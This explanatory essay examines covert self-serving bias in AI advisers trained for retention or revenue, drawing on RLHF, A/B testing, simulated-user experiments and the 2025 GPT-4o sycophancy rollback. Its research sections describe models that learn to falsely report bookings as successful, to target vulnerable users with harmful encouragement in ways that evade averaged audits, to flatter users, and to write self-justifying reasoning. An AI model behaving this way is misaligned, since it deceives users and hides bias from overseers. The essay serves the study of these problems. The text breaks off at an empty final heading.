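# Covert self-serving bias in AI advisers optimised for retention or revenue

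## What covert self-serving bias in advice means

Advice has a covert self-serving bias when it systematically favours whatever benefits the adviser or the adviser's operator, and neither a disclosure nor the advice itself reveals this to the user. (Psychologists use "self-serving bias" differently, for the habit of taking credit for success and blaming others for failure.) The problem was familiar from brokers and salespeople on commission long before computers gave advice. It now extends to AI chatbots because people consult them about money, health and shopping, while the companies that run them earn their revenue from subscriptions and, increasingly, advertising. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia et al., 2026) cites a 2025 measurement that puts product and service recommendations at roughly 2% of ChatGPT conversations. It also reports that OpenAI extended advertising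 in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026.

"Advice" here includes outright recommendations and any comparison, forecast or selection of facts that the user is going to act on. The definition is this broad because an adviser can bias a decision by leaving information out.

### Stakes, benchmarks and proxies

The stake is what the adviser or its operator gains if the user follows one piece of advice rather than another. A travel chatbot whose operator collects a commission on one of two flights has a stake in which flight the user picks. The tilt is the measured difference between the advice an adviser gives and the advice it would give with no stake.

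Judging whether a tilt does harm also requires a user-benefit benchmark, an independent standard of which advice is best for the user. A tilt can exist without doing harm. For example, an assistant that was too quick to recommend cancelling subscriptions might give better advice once its operator had a stake in keeping them.

Companies seldom have such a benchmark for millions of conversations, so they optimise a proxy, something they can measure in its place. The two proxies that matter most here are engagement and retention. Engagement is how much people use a product, counted in clicks, messages, time or sessions. Retention is the share of users who come back, or keep paying, after a set period. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, give working definitions of both used at Chai Research, a company whose chatbots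 play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They measure engagement as the average number of messages a user sends per conversation, and "day X" retention as the fraction of users who chat again on the Xth day after their first conversation. Thirty-day retention takes thirty days to observe, so they trained their system on quicker proxies for it, such as whether the user replied.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, sorts such metrics by whose interests they track. Feedback that tracks the user's benefit creates no conflict. Satisfaction scores track it imperfectly, and relying on them is at first a failure of competence. Lange sees metrics tied to retention or revenue as the main problem, because they connect decisions about the user to the developer's own interests.

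### A worked example: should the user cancel?

A budgeting assistant earns its operator $20 a month from each subscriber, and a user asks it whether to cancel. Let g be the user's monthly gain from leaving: the $20 saved, minus whatever the assistant is worth to that user. The benchmark is to cancel whenever g is above zero. The assistant instead recommends cancelling only when

g > λ × $20,

where λ (lambda) is the weight it gives its own revenue relative to the user's money.

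Suppose that λ is 0.25 and that g varies evenly across users from −$20 to $20. The threshold is then $5, so the assistant says "keep" to everyone whose gain is between $0 and $5, when it should say "cancel". These users occupy $5 of a $40 range, so the assistant gives wrong advice in 12.5% of cases. The wrong advice costs them an average of $2.50 a month. The assistant never says "cancel" to users who should stay, so every error favours the operator.

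Averaged over everyone who asks, users lose about 31 cents a month while the operator keeps an extra $2.50, or eight dollars for each dollar users lose. Doubling λ to 0.5 doubles the share of wrong advice and quadruples users' total loss. At λ = 1, where a dollar of revenue counts as much as a dollar of the user's money, the assistant would never recommend cancelling.

λ summarises an adviser's behaviour, so an outsider can estimate it from the adviser's choices even if it appears nowhere in the code. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do something close to this. They model a chatbot's recommendations as a weighted sum of the user's gain and the company's gain, then fit the two weights to what the chatbot recommends. λ corresponds roughly to the company's weight divided by the user's.

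### Why one conversation reveals almost nothing

Suppose g is $3 for a user. The assistant advises staying and mentions the late fees it helped the user avoid in the spring. Every sentence of this advice may be true, but the user cannot check the verdict against g because they asked for advice precisely because they did not know g.

Now compare an honest but clumsy assistant. It gives its own revenue no weight, but it misjudges g by $5, too high or too low with equal chance. Among 800 users the expected results are:

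| Assistant | Users who hear "keep" | Wrong "keep" | Wrong "cancel" | Average monthly cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, λ = 0 | 400 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Accurate, λ = 0.25 | 500 | 100 | 0 | $2.50 |
| Clumsy, λ = 0 | 400 | 50 | 50 | $2.50 |

The tilted assistant and the clumsy one make equally frequent and equally harmful errors, so they would get the same accuracy score. They differ only in the direction of their errors. A single "keep" is 1.25 times as likely to come from the tilted assistant as from the clumsy one, so it is hardly any evidence of a tilt. Over 800 conversations, the gap of 100 answers is about seven standard deviations, which is far too large to put down to chance.

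Even that count would not establish bias on its own, because most of this product's customers might be people who should keep it. An investigator needs either a benchmark for each user or a paired test, which asks for the same advice twice and changes only the adviser's stake. Here, seven pairs in eight would show no change, because the tilt alters the answer only when g lies between $0 and $5. A changed answer in one pair may also be noise. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked consumer chatbots the same shopping questions three times, the answers disagreed about whether to call any product "best" for 27 to 40% of the questions, depending on the system. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same limit in *Value Leakage*. Their experiments on language models measure bias across many answers and cannot show whether any particular answer was biased.

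### What makes the bias covert

The user pays the $20 and knows who receives it, but cannot see λ. A bias is covert when the tilt is hidden from the user, even if the stake is visible.

Definitions of covertness differ a little. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, define it as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Betley and colleagues call an influence covert if a user who took the model's own statements at face value would believe the answer to be unbiased. Their scheme allows for an awkward middle case, in which a model discloses a possible conflict of interest but not whether it affected the answer. For example, if a budgeting assistant adds "I am made by the company you would be leaving", the user learns about the stake but still can't tell whether the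 threshold is $0 or $5.

Bias can be covert without anyone hiding it. A bias the operator has never noticed is as covert to the user as one the operator knows about but doesn't disclose.

### What "without intent" means

For a company, covert self-serving bias means that no one there asked for advice that favours the company, though someone may well have asked for better retention. Irvine and colleagues openly set out to raise retention, and a team can do that without discussing what the chatbot should tell a user who wants to leave. On Lange's fiduciary view, which borrows from the law on trustees and agents, such a company has a conflict of interest whatever anyone there intends.

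A training process has no aims, so "incentive" is the more useful word. Carroll and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour exists if the behaviour increases the reward a system receives during training. The system may still not learn the behaviour if it has too little data or training.

Intent is harder to establish for the model. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they make no claim about minds. A budgeting assistant could behave as if λ were 0.25 without reasoning about revenue at all. It could also consider revenue and see nothing wrong. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) documents this second kind of reasoning in models working on business decisions with information about an executive's bonus. In one trial, a model worked out that dropping a research programme would qualify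 the chief executive for a $250,000 bonus, and also wrote that the assessment must be objective. Models in these trials can openly give the bonus as a business reason, which is different from recognising a conflict and concealing it. The experiments do not establish what steps the models follow internally.

### Feedback training and A/B tests

A language model first learns to predict text. Companies then train it further on judgments of its answers, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard set-up, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, lay out, human raters compare two answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r such that the gap between two scores predicts the raters' choice:

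probability that raters prefer answer y to answer y′ = σ(r(y) − r(y′)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. If raters systematically favour some quality in an answer, the scores will tend to favour it as well, whether or not anyone meant to teach it.

The feedback can also come from customers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. An April 2025 update to the GPT-4o model added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to these signals.

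After training candidate models, a company uses A/B tests to help decide which one to release. It gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the results. OpenAI says it looks at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, among other things. In the GPT-4o case, some expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the A/B results were good. Within days, the company began withdrawing it because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The Decoder, summarising reporting by the New York Times, says the favoured version had won its A/B tests because users came back more often.

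In such a test of the budgeting assistant, 50% of the users who ask about cancelling and follow the advice would still be paying under λ = 0, compared with 62.5% under λ = 0.25, so a team that compared only those figures would ship the tilted version.

### Error, advertising, deception and sycophancy

Ordinary errors don't systematically favour the operator or the user. Wu and colleagues recount how Air Canada's customer chatbot promised a refund policy that did not exist, which the airline eventually had to honour. That mistake cost the airline money, and about half of all innocent mistakes about refunds should do the same.

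Open advertising is self-serving but not covert. If the budgeting assistant shows a labelled banner for its own annual plan beside the answer, the user knows the company is promoting its own product and can discount the message. But if the same commercial interest also affects the wording of the answer, that influence is covert, because the label covers only the banner.

Deliberate deception requires someone who intends to create a false belief. For example, a comparison website might sell the places in its table and present the table as an objective ranking. Wu and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission treats undisclosed paid rankings as deceptive. The self-serving adviser in the cancellation example may say nothing false, and perhaps nobody intended it to mislead.

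Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It follows the user's opinion rather than the operator's revenue. Suppose a user for whom g is −$15 decides after a bad week to cancel the subscription, and a sycophantic assistant agrees. The user loses $15 a month in value and the operator loses $20. The tilted assistant would have correctly advised keeping the subscription. Sycophancy can still increase the operator's revenue over time if flattered users return more often, and there is measured evidence on whether they do.

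### Prompted, learned and deployed evidence

Studies of AI advisers look for bias in different places, and a finding from one place does not transfer to another without further argument.

Prompted evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers write the stake into the instructions. Wu and colleagues used the operator's standing instructions to suggest that flight-booking models give priority to airlines that paid a commission. Eighteen of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it was nearly twice the price. This shows that models will act on a stake once someone points it out, but not how often training alone would produce the same bias. Most chatbot experiments are prompted in this way, whereas the concern about retention and revenue is mainly about what models learn in training.

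Showing that a bias is learned requires finding it when the model has no instruction to favour anyone. Betley and colleagues tested models with a user who asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop within five years and mentioned possibly investing in a named AI company. Anthropic's Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias toward OpenAI, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google. Part of the effect may come from models interpreting the question as being about the named company. The rest presumably comes from training, but the experiment does not identify which part of training, and it provides no evidence that optimising for retention or revenue is the cause.

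Deployed evidence comes from the product that people use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues collected 1,536 answers to real shopping questions, both from consumer products and from the developer interfaces (APIs) that researchers usually test. When identical questions were sent moments apart, ChatGPT's consumer version and its API shared only 12% of the source websites they displayed, so a result from the API may not hold for the product. But an outside auditor cannot remove the operator's stake, and without that comparison can describe what a chatbot recommends but cannot measure how much the stake biases it.

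## How optimising for retention can tilt advice without anyone intending it

To improve the budgeting assistant, the company's engineers build ten candidate versions. They adjust the tone in one and the training data in another, but nobody deliberately changes the advice about cancelling. The versions will still differ slightly in that advice, because changing one behaviour of a language model tends to change others. One version dwells on the features a user has already set up, while another gives the cancellation link sooner.

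The company gives each version of the adviser to a random group of users for a month and counts who is still paying. Speed, accuracy and charm all affect the count, and advice about cancelling has a small effect too, since users who are told to keep their subscription are more likely to stay. The company ships the version with the best retention, builds ten more from it and runs the test again. Each new batch inherits the traits that helped the last version retain users, which may include a slight tilt towards advising them not to cancel.

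Optimising for retention gives the model habits, some of which happen to bring in money. It might keep advising users to keep their subscriptions even if it were told that the company no longer earned anything from them. To measure this tilt, an investigator would have to compare the model with a version the company had chosen on some other criterion, and outsiders rarely have access to such a version.

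### The arithmetic of picking the best retainer

Measure each version's tilt T and retention R in standard deviations from the average of its batch. Suppose that the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ (rho). Tilt then splits into a part that moves with retention and a part that does not:

T = ρR + √(1 − ρ²) × ε,

where ε is a standard normal variable independent of R. Choosing the version with the highest R leaves the average of ε at zero, so

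expected tilt of the winner = ρ × E[max of n standard normals].

With ten versions, the expected maximum is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If ρ is 0.3, the winner's tilt is on average 0.46 standard deviations above its batch's mean. If each new batch is centred on the previous winner and varies as widely as the last batch, the tilt shifts by a total of 2.3 standard deviations on average after five rounds.

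| Versions per round | Expected maximum | Shift per round, ρ = 0.3 | Shift after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 3.8 |

Suppose the budgeting assistant starts with an average λ of zero, and λ has a standard deviation of 0.05 across versions. After five rounds of choosing among ten versions, the expected λ is about 0.115. The assistant then says "keep" to users who would gain up to $2.31 a month by leaving, which is wrong advice for 5.8% of those who ask. Reaching an expected λ of 0.25 would take eleven rounds.

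The drift is hard for the company to notice, and an engineer who compared one release with the previous one would probably find nothing worth reporting. A single winner's tilt has an expected value of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.97, so in nearly a third of rounds the company ships a version that is less tilted than its batch average. Even after five rounds, there is about a one in seven chance that the total shift is negative.

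A team might instead test one update at a time and ship it whenever retention rises. With the same ρ, each update that passes adds an average of 0.24 standard deviations of tilt, measured across updates. Half the updates fail, so the average drift is 0.12 per update tested. Testing twenty updates adds about as much tilt as five contests among ten candidates each.

With enough users, a retention test can pick up a tilt in something as rare as advice about cancelling. Suppose 2% of subscribers ask about it in a given month, and the tilt raises the share of them who stay from 50% to 62.5%. Overall retention then rises by a quarter of a percentage point. If monthly retention is around 95%, a company needs about 120,000 users in each group to detect that reliably, which is a lot for a start-up but very little for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. The effect is weaker at smaller companies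 because their retention measurements are noisier. If half the variance in measured retention is noise, the effective correlation falls from 0.3 to 0.21, and the five-round shift falls from 2.3 to 1.6.

### When the drift stalls or reverses

The value of 0.3 for ρ is illustrative, and whether optimisation increases tilt depends on the sign of the real figure. If ρ is zero, tilt changes at random, with no expected direction. If ρ is negative, the same procedure removes tilt, which could happen if badly advised users notice and leave. The sign may also depend on how long the company tracks retention, since a user whom the assistant talks into staying may be pleased after a month and resentful after a year. Whether reputation corrects the tilt in the long run is a question for game theory.

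The shift also grows over repeated rounds only if the company keeps testing new variation. A company that tests the same ten versions five times will keep finding roughly the same winner, and the shift will stay at 0.46. Variation can also run out, since an assistant that already tells everyone to stay cannot tilt any further in that direction. The normal distribution is another simplifying assumption. If the most tilted versions are so pushy that they drive users away, the correlation can hold in the middle of the range and fail at the top, where the company is picking.

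A second criterion can cancel the drift. Suppose the company also measures how much each version benefits users, that this score correlates at −0.3 with tilt, and that the company ranks versions by the sum of the two standardised scores. The correlations then offset each other and the expected shift is zero. But this requires a user-benefit benchmark, and companies usually optimise for retention because they lack one.

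### Does A/B testing favour return visits over help?

A/B testing arguably already optimises commercial chatbots for retention. Companies update these products constantly, and any update can change behaviours it was not meant to affect. A/B tests are the standard protection against such accidents. Retention is probably among the main things they track, because it is easier to measure than whether users got what they needed and is more closely tied to earnings. If updates were random mutations, this process would be evolution, with updates selected for their effect on retention. It also resembles a crude form of reinforcement learning in which an update is kept if it scores 1 and discarded if it scores 0.

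Making a model more helpful does raise retention, but there are easier ways to keep people. A model can agree with them, end each answer with another question, or avoid saying "I don't know" in case they try a competitor. It can recommend a paid upgrade to someone who could get the same feature free elsewhere, which is plainly self-serving advice. These habits might also spread to other tasks. A model that avoids mentioning alternatives might pick its own maker's models when a user asks it to build an app, and one that prolongs sessions might teach a student less per session.

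A/B testing is a very weak optimiser. A decision to ship or reject an update carries at most one bit of information, and a contest among ten versions carries at most 3.3, whereas training on user ratings can draw on millions of labels. It is therefore doubtful that A/B tests alone have done much to shape chatbots so far. They can still tilt advice, because pushing one trait in one direction takes little information. In the arithmetic above, five contests of ten use at most 17 bits and move tilt by 2.3 standard deviations. However, selection only works on traits that some candidates already have. It can favour a version that is slow to mention the cancellation link, but it will not invent an elaborate sales strategy that none of the candidates had.

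OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that people return to things that are useful. The company pays attention to whether users come back daily, weekly or monthly because that shows the product is "useful enough to come back to". It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and that users whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will want to subscribe long term. In the terms used here, OpenAI expects ρ to be zero or negative. That is plausible where users can check the result, for example by running the code they asked for. It is much less plausible for the person who asked whether to cancel, because someone who stays never finds out whether leaving would have been better.

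Tests on current users will also tend to understate how many people are put off by tilted advice, because anyone whom an earlier version annoyed enough to leave is not included.

### Training on what users do

A company can also train on users' behaviour directly, which is a much stronger form of optimisation than choosing among finished versions. Irvine and colleagues published an early example from Chai. They trained a reward model on millions of chatbot replies to predict how users would react to each one. At every turn, the chatbot drafted four replies and sent the one with the highest score. This applied best-of-n selection within the conversation without changing the chatbot's own weights. If scores are normally distributed, the best of four replies scores on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean.

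They tried three targets for the reward model: that the conversation would continue, that the user would not ask for the reply to be regenerated, and both together. A thirty-day A/B test on new users gave these changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
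| User does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Optimising chatbots for replies that users accepted raised retention twice as much as optimising them for longer conversations, although it barely lengthened conversations. This gives some support to OpenAI's side of the argument, since satisfying users retained them better than keeping them talking. But Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether anyone was better off, and these were entertainment chatbots, which may not have been giving advice at all. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a follow-up from Chai, concedes that retention may not perfectly match what is truly of interest. Its remedy is to add average time spent per user, which is another measure of engagement.

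Meta tried something similar on a general assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that people could attach to a Meta AI message, which only about 0.1% of messages received. The team chose it partly because it correlated with retention. Users whose share of Love reactions was ten points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The team trained a reward model on a million messages to predict the reaction, then trained versions of Llama on this reward together with rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying the weight on the Love reward.

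In live A/B tests, the version with the heaviest weight got 28% more Love reactions than the baseline. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%. With a lighter weight, Love reactions rose by 9.7% and helpfulness fell by 4%. The models' tone became more cheerful, and the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, because users seldom react warmly to them.

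This is good evidence that optimising a proxy for retention can change a deployed model in unwanted ways, because nobody had asked for a less helpful assistant. Both Love-trained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the heavily trained one sometimes said goodbye for no reason. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. Meta chose this signal for its link to retention, but it produced a model that ended conversations early, which Han and colleagues suspected was bad for engagement. Which way a model leans therefore depends on the details of the proxy, and cannot be predicted just from knowing that the company wants users to return.

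### Experiments with simulated users

Ethical limits keep experiments on live users from going very far, so the most detailed evidence on what such training can do to advice comes from simulations. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for these experiments. It started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and at first behaved almost entirely well, and used other language models to play the users.

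Their method was a loop. The current model talked to simulated users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations, using an algorithm (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) that needs only single ratings and no side-by-side comparisons. The updated model then went back to talk to more users. They ran this loop in four settings:

- In the therapy setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to give it.
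- In the booking setting, the model's booking tool failed where the user could not see it. The model learned to report success anyway, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In the action-advice setting, users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying a cigarette. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- In the political setting, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied, however extreme.

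These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. The booking case comes closest to covert self-serving advice, because raising a doubt about the weather in New York protects the model's rating while sounding like concern for the traveller.

In the first runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mostly sensible population, in which as few as 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions, encouraged them, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. If it had to treat all users alike, the 2% would have been too few to shift its behaviour. Because it could tell them apart, it could raise its score with them without lowering it with the others. An audit that averages over all users would make the effect look fifty times smaller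 than it is among the 2%.

The attempted remedies worked unevenly. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests had often missed the problem anyway, and they showed no difference from the original model when only 2% of users were vulnerable. The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying that bookings had succeeded but began steering users away from booking, which is harder to detect. The models' written reasoning shifted to justify whatever the training had rewarded.

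This experiment trained models on immediate approval, in conversations of one or two turns. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. Retention unfolds over weeks, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would learn to give up a good rating today for a subscription next month.

Later work has extended the finding to sales. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to write product pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, keeping whichever version a simulated audience preferred. In the sales task, one training method raised a Llama model's win rate against the untrained version by 5.9 percentage points, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Human judges also preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of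 925 comparisons. Across both models and all tasks, bad behaviour increased on nine of ten measures.

El and Zou's figures only partly support their interpretation of this as a trade-off between competitive success and honesty. Under the simpler of their two training methods, a Qwen model's misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43% while its sales hardly changed. The Llama model produced less disinformation as it became more engaging on social media. Training on audience approval tended to make the models less truthful, but their falsehoods did not always explain their success with the audience.

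Users react to very few of a chatbot's messages, so it matters whether a habit learned from feedback on one subject carries over to others. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical models on synthetic feedback from mostly Democratic or mostly Republican audiences. The two models in each pair then gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the model family. In one family, the political gap largely persisted on topics left out of training, while in the other two this transfer was patchy. More feedback from the same audience widened the gap. Pooling everyone's feedback almost closed it, though this was tested in only a single run on a very small model. The study covered political opinions rather than advice about subscriptions, but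 its results make it harder to assume that a habit learned in one kind of conversation stays there.

Even feedback with no obvious flaw may not be safe. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a model can become progressively misaligned when it updates continuously on what simulated users say, even when those users are encouraging learners who accept refusals without objection.

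All these experiments depend on language models imitating customers, and there is reason to doubt that they do it well. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared human and simulated users in similar conversations. The simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, and became more so as the conversation went on, while the humans were less sycophantic than the models. Models trained on simulated users may therefore be learning from users who are unusually easy to please, so the effect sizes should not be assumed to hold for real products.

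### ChatGPT in the spring of 2025

The best-documented case in a real product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. It combined both mechanisms, because OpenAI trained the model partly on users' ratings and then chose it partly by A/B test. The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs the decision from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

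By that spring, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for the product team. Engineers built many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back daily. This was a single round of the selection process described above, with only a few candidates.

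Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users excessively. OpenAI gave more weight to the performance figures and completed the release on Friday, April 25. Users soon posted examples of absurd flattery. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday.

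OpenAI traced the problem to a combination of changes, including the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, that had each looked beneficial on its own. The company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. None of its pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy, so the only evidence against the A/B results was the testers' impressions. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* describes a wider reliance on such signals. ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this data showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning, so users could like a model more even if it hadn't become more capable.

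OpenAI rolled back only as far as GG, a version from late March. Chief executive Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Repeated selection would produce consecutive flattering releases, but two are too few to establish a trend.

The commercial pressure continued. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less, and some complained that it was cold. In October, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reports that Altman later called for "better use of user signals". OpenAI says it has changed how it uses feedback. When Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reviewed the episode in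 July 2025, the company had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged independent verification of them.

The update did affect advice. Georgetown's review includes a report that ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. This is evidence from a deployed product that user ratings and return rates can push a model's advice in a direction its maker had explicitly told the model to avoid. We cannot tell from this episode how much of the effect came from the training and how much from the A/B test, since HH went through both.

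HH is much weaker evidence of self-serving bias. It leaned toward what users wanted to hear, and OpenAI gained only if they came back. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters give figures on whether HH was more likely than its rivals to recommend a paid plan or discourage someone from cancelling. Users also caught the flattery in two days because it was overt. They would have had nothing to post if a version of ChatGPT had instead been slightly too slow to recommend a competitor.

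## Bias the adviser does not recognise, in people and in language models

Asking a chatbot about its motives might not reveal a bias that users have missed. Some human advisers who stand to earn a commission come to believe their own biased advice, and economists have found ways to detect this without relying on the advisers' own accounts. Language models can behave in similar-looking ways, but the cause is harder to identify.

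### How a commission changes an adviser's judgment

In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) asked people to recommend one of two investments to a client and paid them a commission that depended on their choice. Advisers who learned about the commission before they evaluated the investments were more likely to give biased advice than those who learned about it only afterwards.

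Every adviser knew about the commission before making a recommendation, so those willing to mislead a client for money could have done so in either group. The extra bias in the first group therefore probably arose while they were judging the investments. Someone who already knows which option pays the commission can give more weight to its good points and still feel honest, which is harder after deciding that the other option is better. The difference between the groups may understate the self-deception, since some advisers in the second group could have revised their opinions once they heard about the commission.

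An adviser who has come to believe in an option might go on recommending it when the money is gone. Chen and Gesche (2016), in *Persistent bias in advice-giving*, tested this with three risky options. Option A was so risky that only people who enjoy risk should prefer it. They offered one group of advisers a small bonus for recommending A to a client who did not know the odds, and offered a control group nothing. All the advisers then chose an option for themselves and advised a second client, with no bonus for either decision. Chen and Gesche's *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice* (2016) gives the results:

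| Decision | Advisers first offered a bonus | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended A to the first client | More than half | Almost none |
| Chose A for themselves | Almost three times the control group's share | Just under 10% |
| Recommended A to the second client | 30% | Almost none |

The advisers' choices for themselves are the best evidence of what they believed, because they bore the consequences of a bad choice. The bonus raised the share who recommended A by about 50 percentage points or more, but it raised the share who chose A for themselves by less than 20. So at most about two in five of the advisers whom the bonus swayed seem to have come to prefer A. The rest recommended A for the bonus but chose something else for themselves, which suggests that they knew their advice was biased.

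Chen and Gesche attribute the persistence to self-image. Advisers who recommended A for a bonus and then rejected it without one would have to admit that the bonus had corrupted them. They can avoid this by deciding that A is a good option, and then keep recommending it with a clear conscience. Chen and Gesche suggest that a ban on commissions, such as Britain's under the Retail Distribution Review, might therefore take a long time to change the advice of people who had earned commissions for years. Their experiment followed each adviser for only one more client, so it does not show how long the effect lasts.

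### Advisers who buy what they sell

Professional advisers also invest their own money, which makes a larger test possible. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2018) compared the personal portfolios of 3,276 advisers with those of 488,263 clients, using records from two Canadian firms for 1999 to 2013. The advisers earned commissions on the mutual funds they sold, and Canadian law did not require them to put clients' interests first. If they had recommended expensive funds only for the commission, we would expect them to have bought cheaper ones for themselves.

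The advisers invested their own money much as their clients did. Their funds charged an average of 2.43% a year, compared with 2.36% for their clients' funds. The advisers held 1.2% of their money in passive funds, which track an index and usually charge less, and clients held 1.5%. After all fees and commissions, both groups earned about 3% a year less than market benchmarks with similar risk.

Advisers probably did not hold bad funds just to persuade clients to buy them, since clients could see an adviser's portfolio only if the adviser chose to show it. Linnainmaa and colleagues also followed more than 400 advisers who left the industry, and found that after leaving they kept buying funds that were just as expensive for their type. Advisers would have earned 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying their clients' portfolios exactly, so some of their worst choices are hard to explain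 as attempts to persuade clients.

The Canadian advisers had invested in much the same way before they started advising, so the job does not appear to have taught them to believe in expensive funds. In Chen and Gesche's experiment, by contrast, participants developed their preference after the bonus was introduced.

A firm could exploit this by hiring people who will sincerely give expensive advice. Linnainmaa and colleagues raise that possibility but doubt it explains their results, because the advisers were independent franchisees whom the two firms barely screened. But the advisers did need to attract and keep clients. Those with more than 100 clients had a 98.9% chance of still being in business a year later, compared with 81.2% for those with five or fewer, many of whom were beginners. Advisers who bought expensive funds had, if anything, more clients than their peers. This resembles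 choosing chatbot versions by retention, because an adviser with costly beliefs can stay in business without anyone noticing the bias, as long as clients don't leave.

Linnainmaa and colleagues show that an adviser can be entirely sincere and still give advice that costs clients money and earns the adviser a commission. They don't claim that conflicts of interest are harmless. Other advisers may respond strongly to commissions, and the results may not hold in other countries.

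### What feedback training does to a model's reasoning

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to let researchers observe directly what economists have to infer. Williams and colleagues examined this reasoning in the models they had trained on simulated users' ratings. They gave one of their therapy models a private scratchpad and showed it the same user twice, once with traits suggesting gullibility and once with traits suggesting independence. The model's reasoning and advice both changed, and in its reasoning it defended the user's harmful habit only in the gullible version.

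This reasoning almost always appealed to the user's own good, even in cases the researchers had written to make that as difficult as possible. It sometimes misread the facts about the user. It often expressed willingness to manipulate users for their supposed benefit, and in rare cases it gave an openly harmful motive. When the researchers asked models to justify their earlier harmful advice, the models described it as harmless.

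Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning), after the human tendency to build a case for a conclusion one already favours. The models had not used a scratchpad during training, so the ratings never directly rewarded them for writing good excuses there. Williams and colleagues speculate that the models had absorbed the justifications they learned to give users and carried them over into the scratchpad. They base this on reading examples from small models and give no figure for how common it is.

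The explanation for self-deception in people does not easily apply to language models. Chen and Gesche's advisers may have changed their opinions to avoid seeing themselves as corrupt, but this training did not require a model to have a self-image to protect or to know about a stake. The models received higher ratings for certain answers, and afterwards produced both those answers and reasons for them.

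### Models that work towards an executive's bonus

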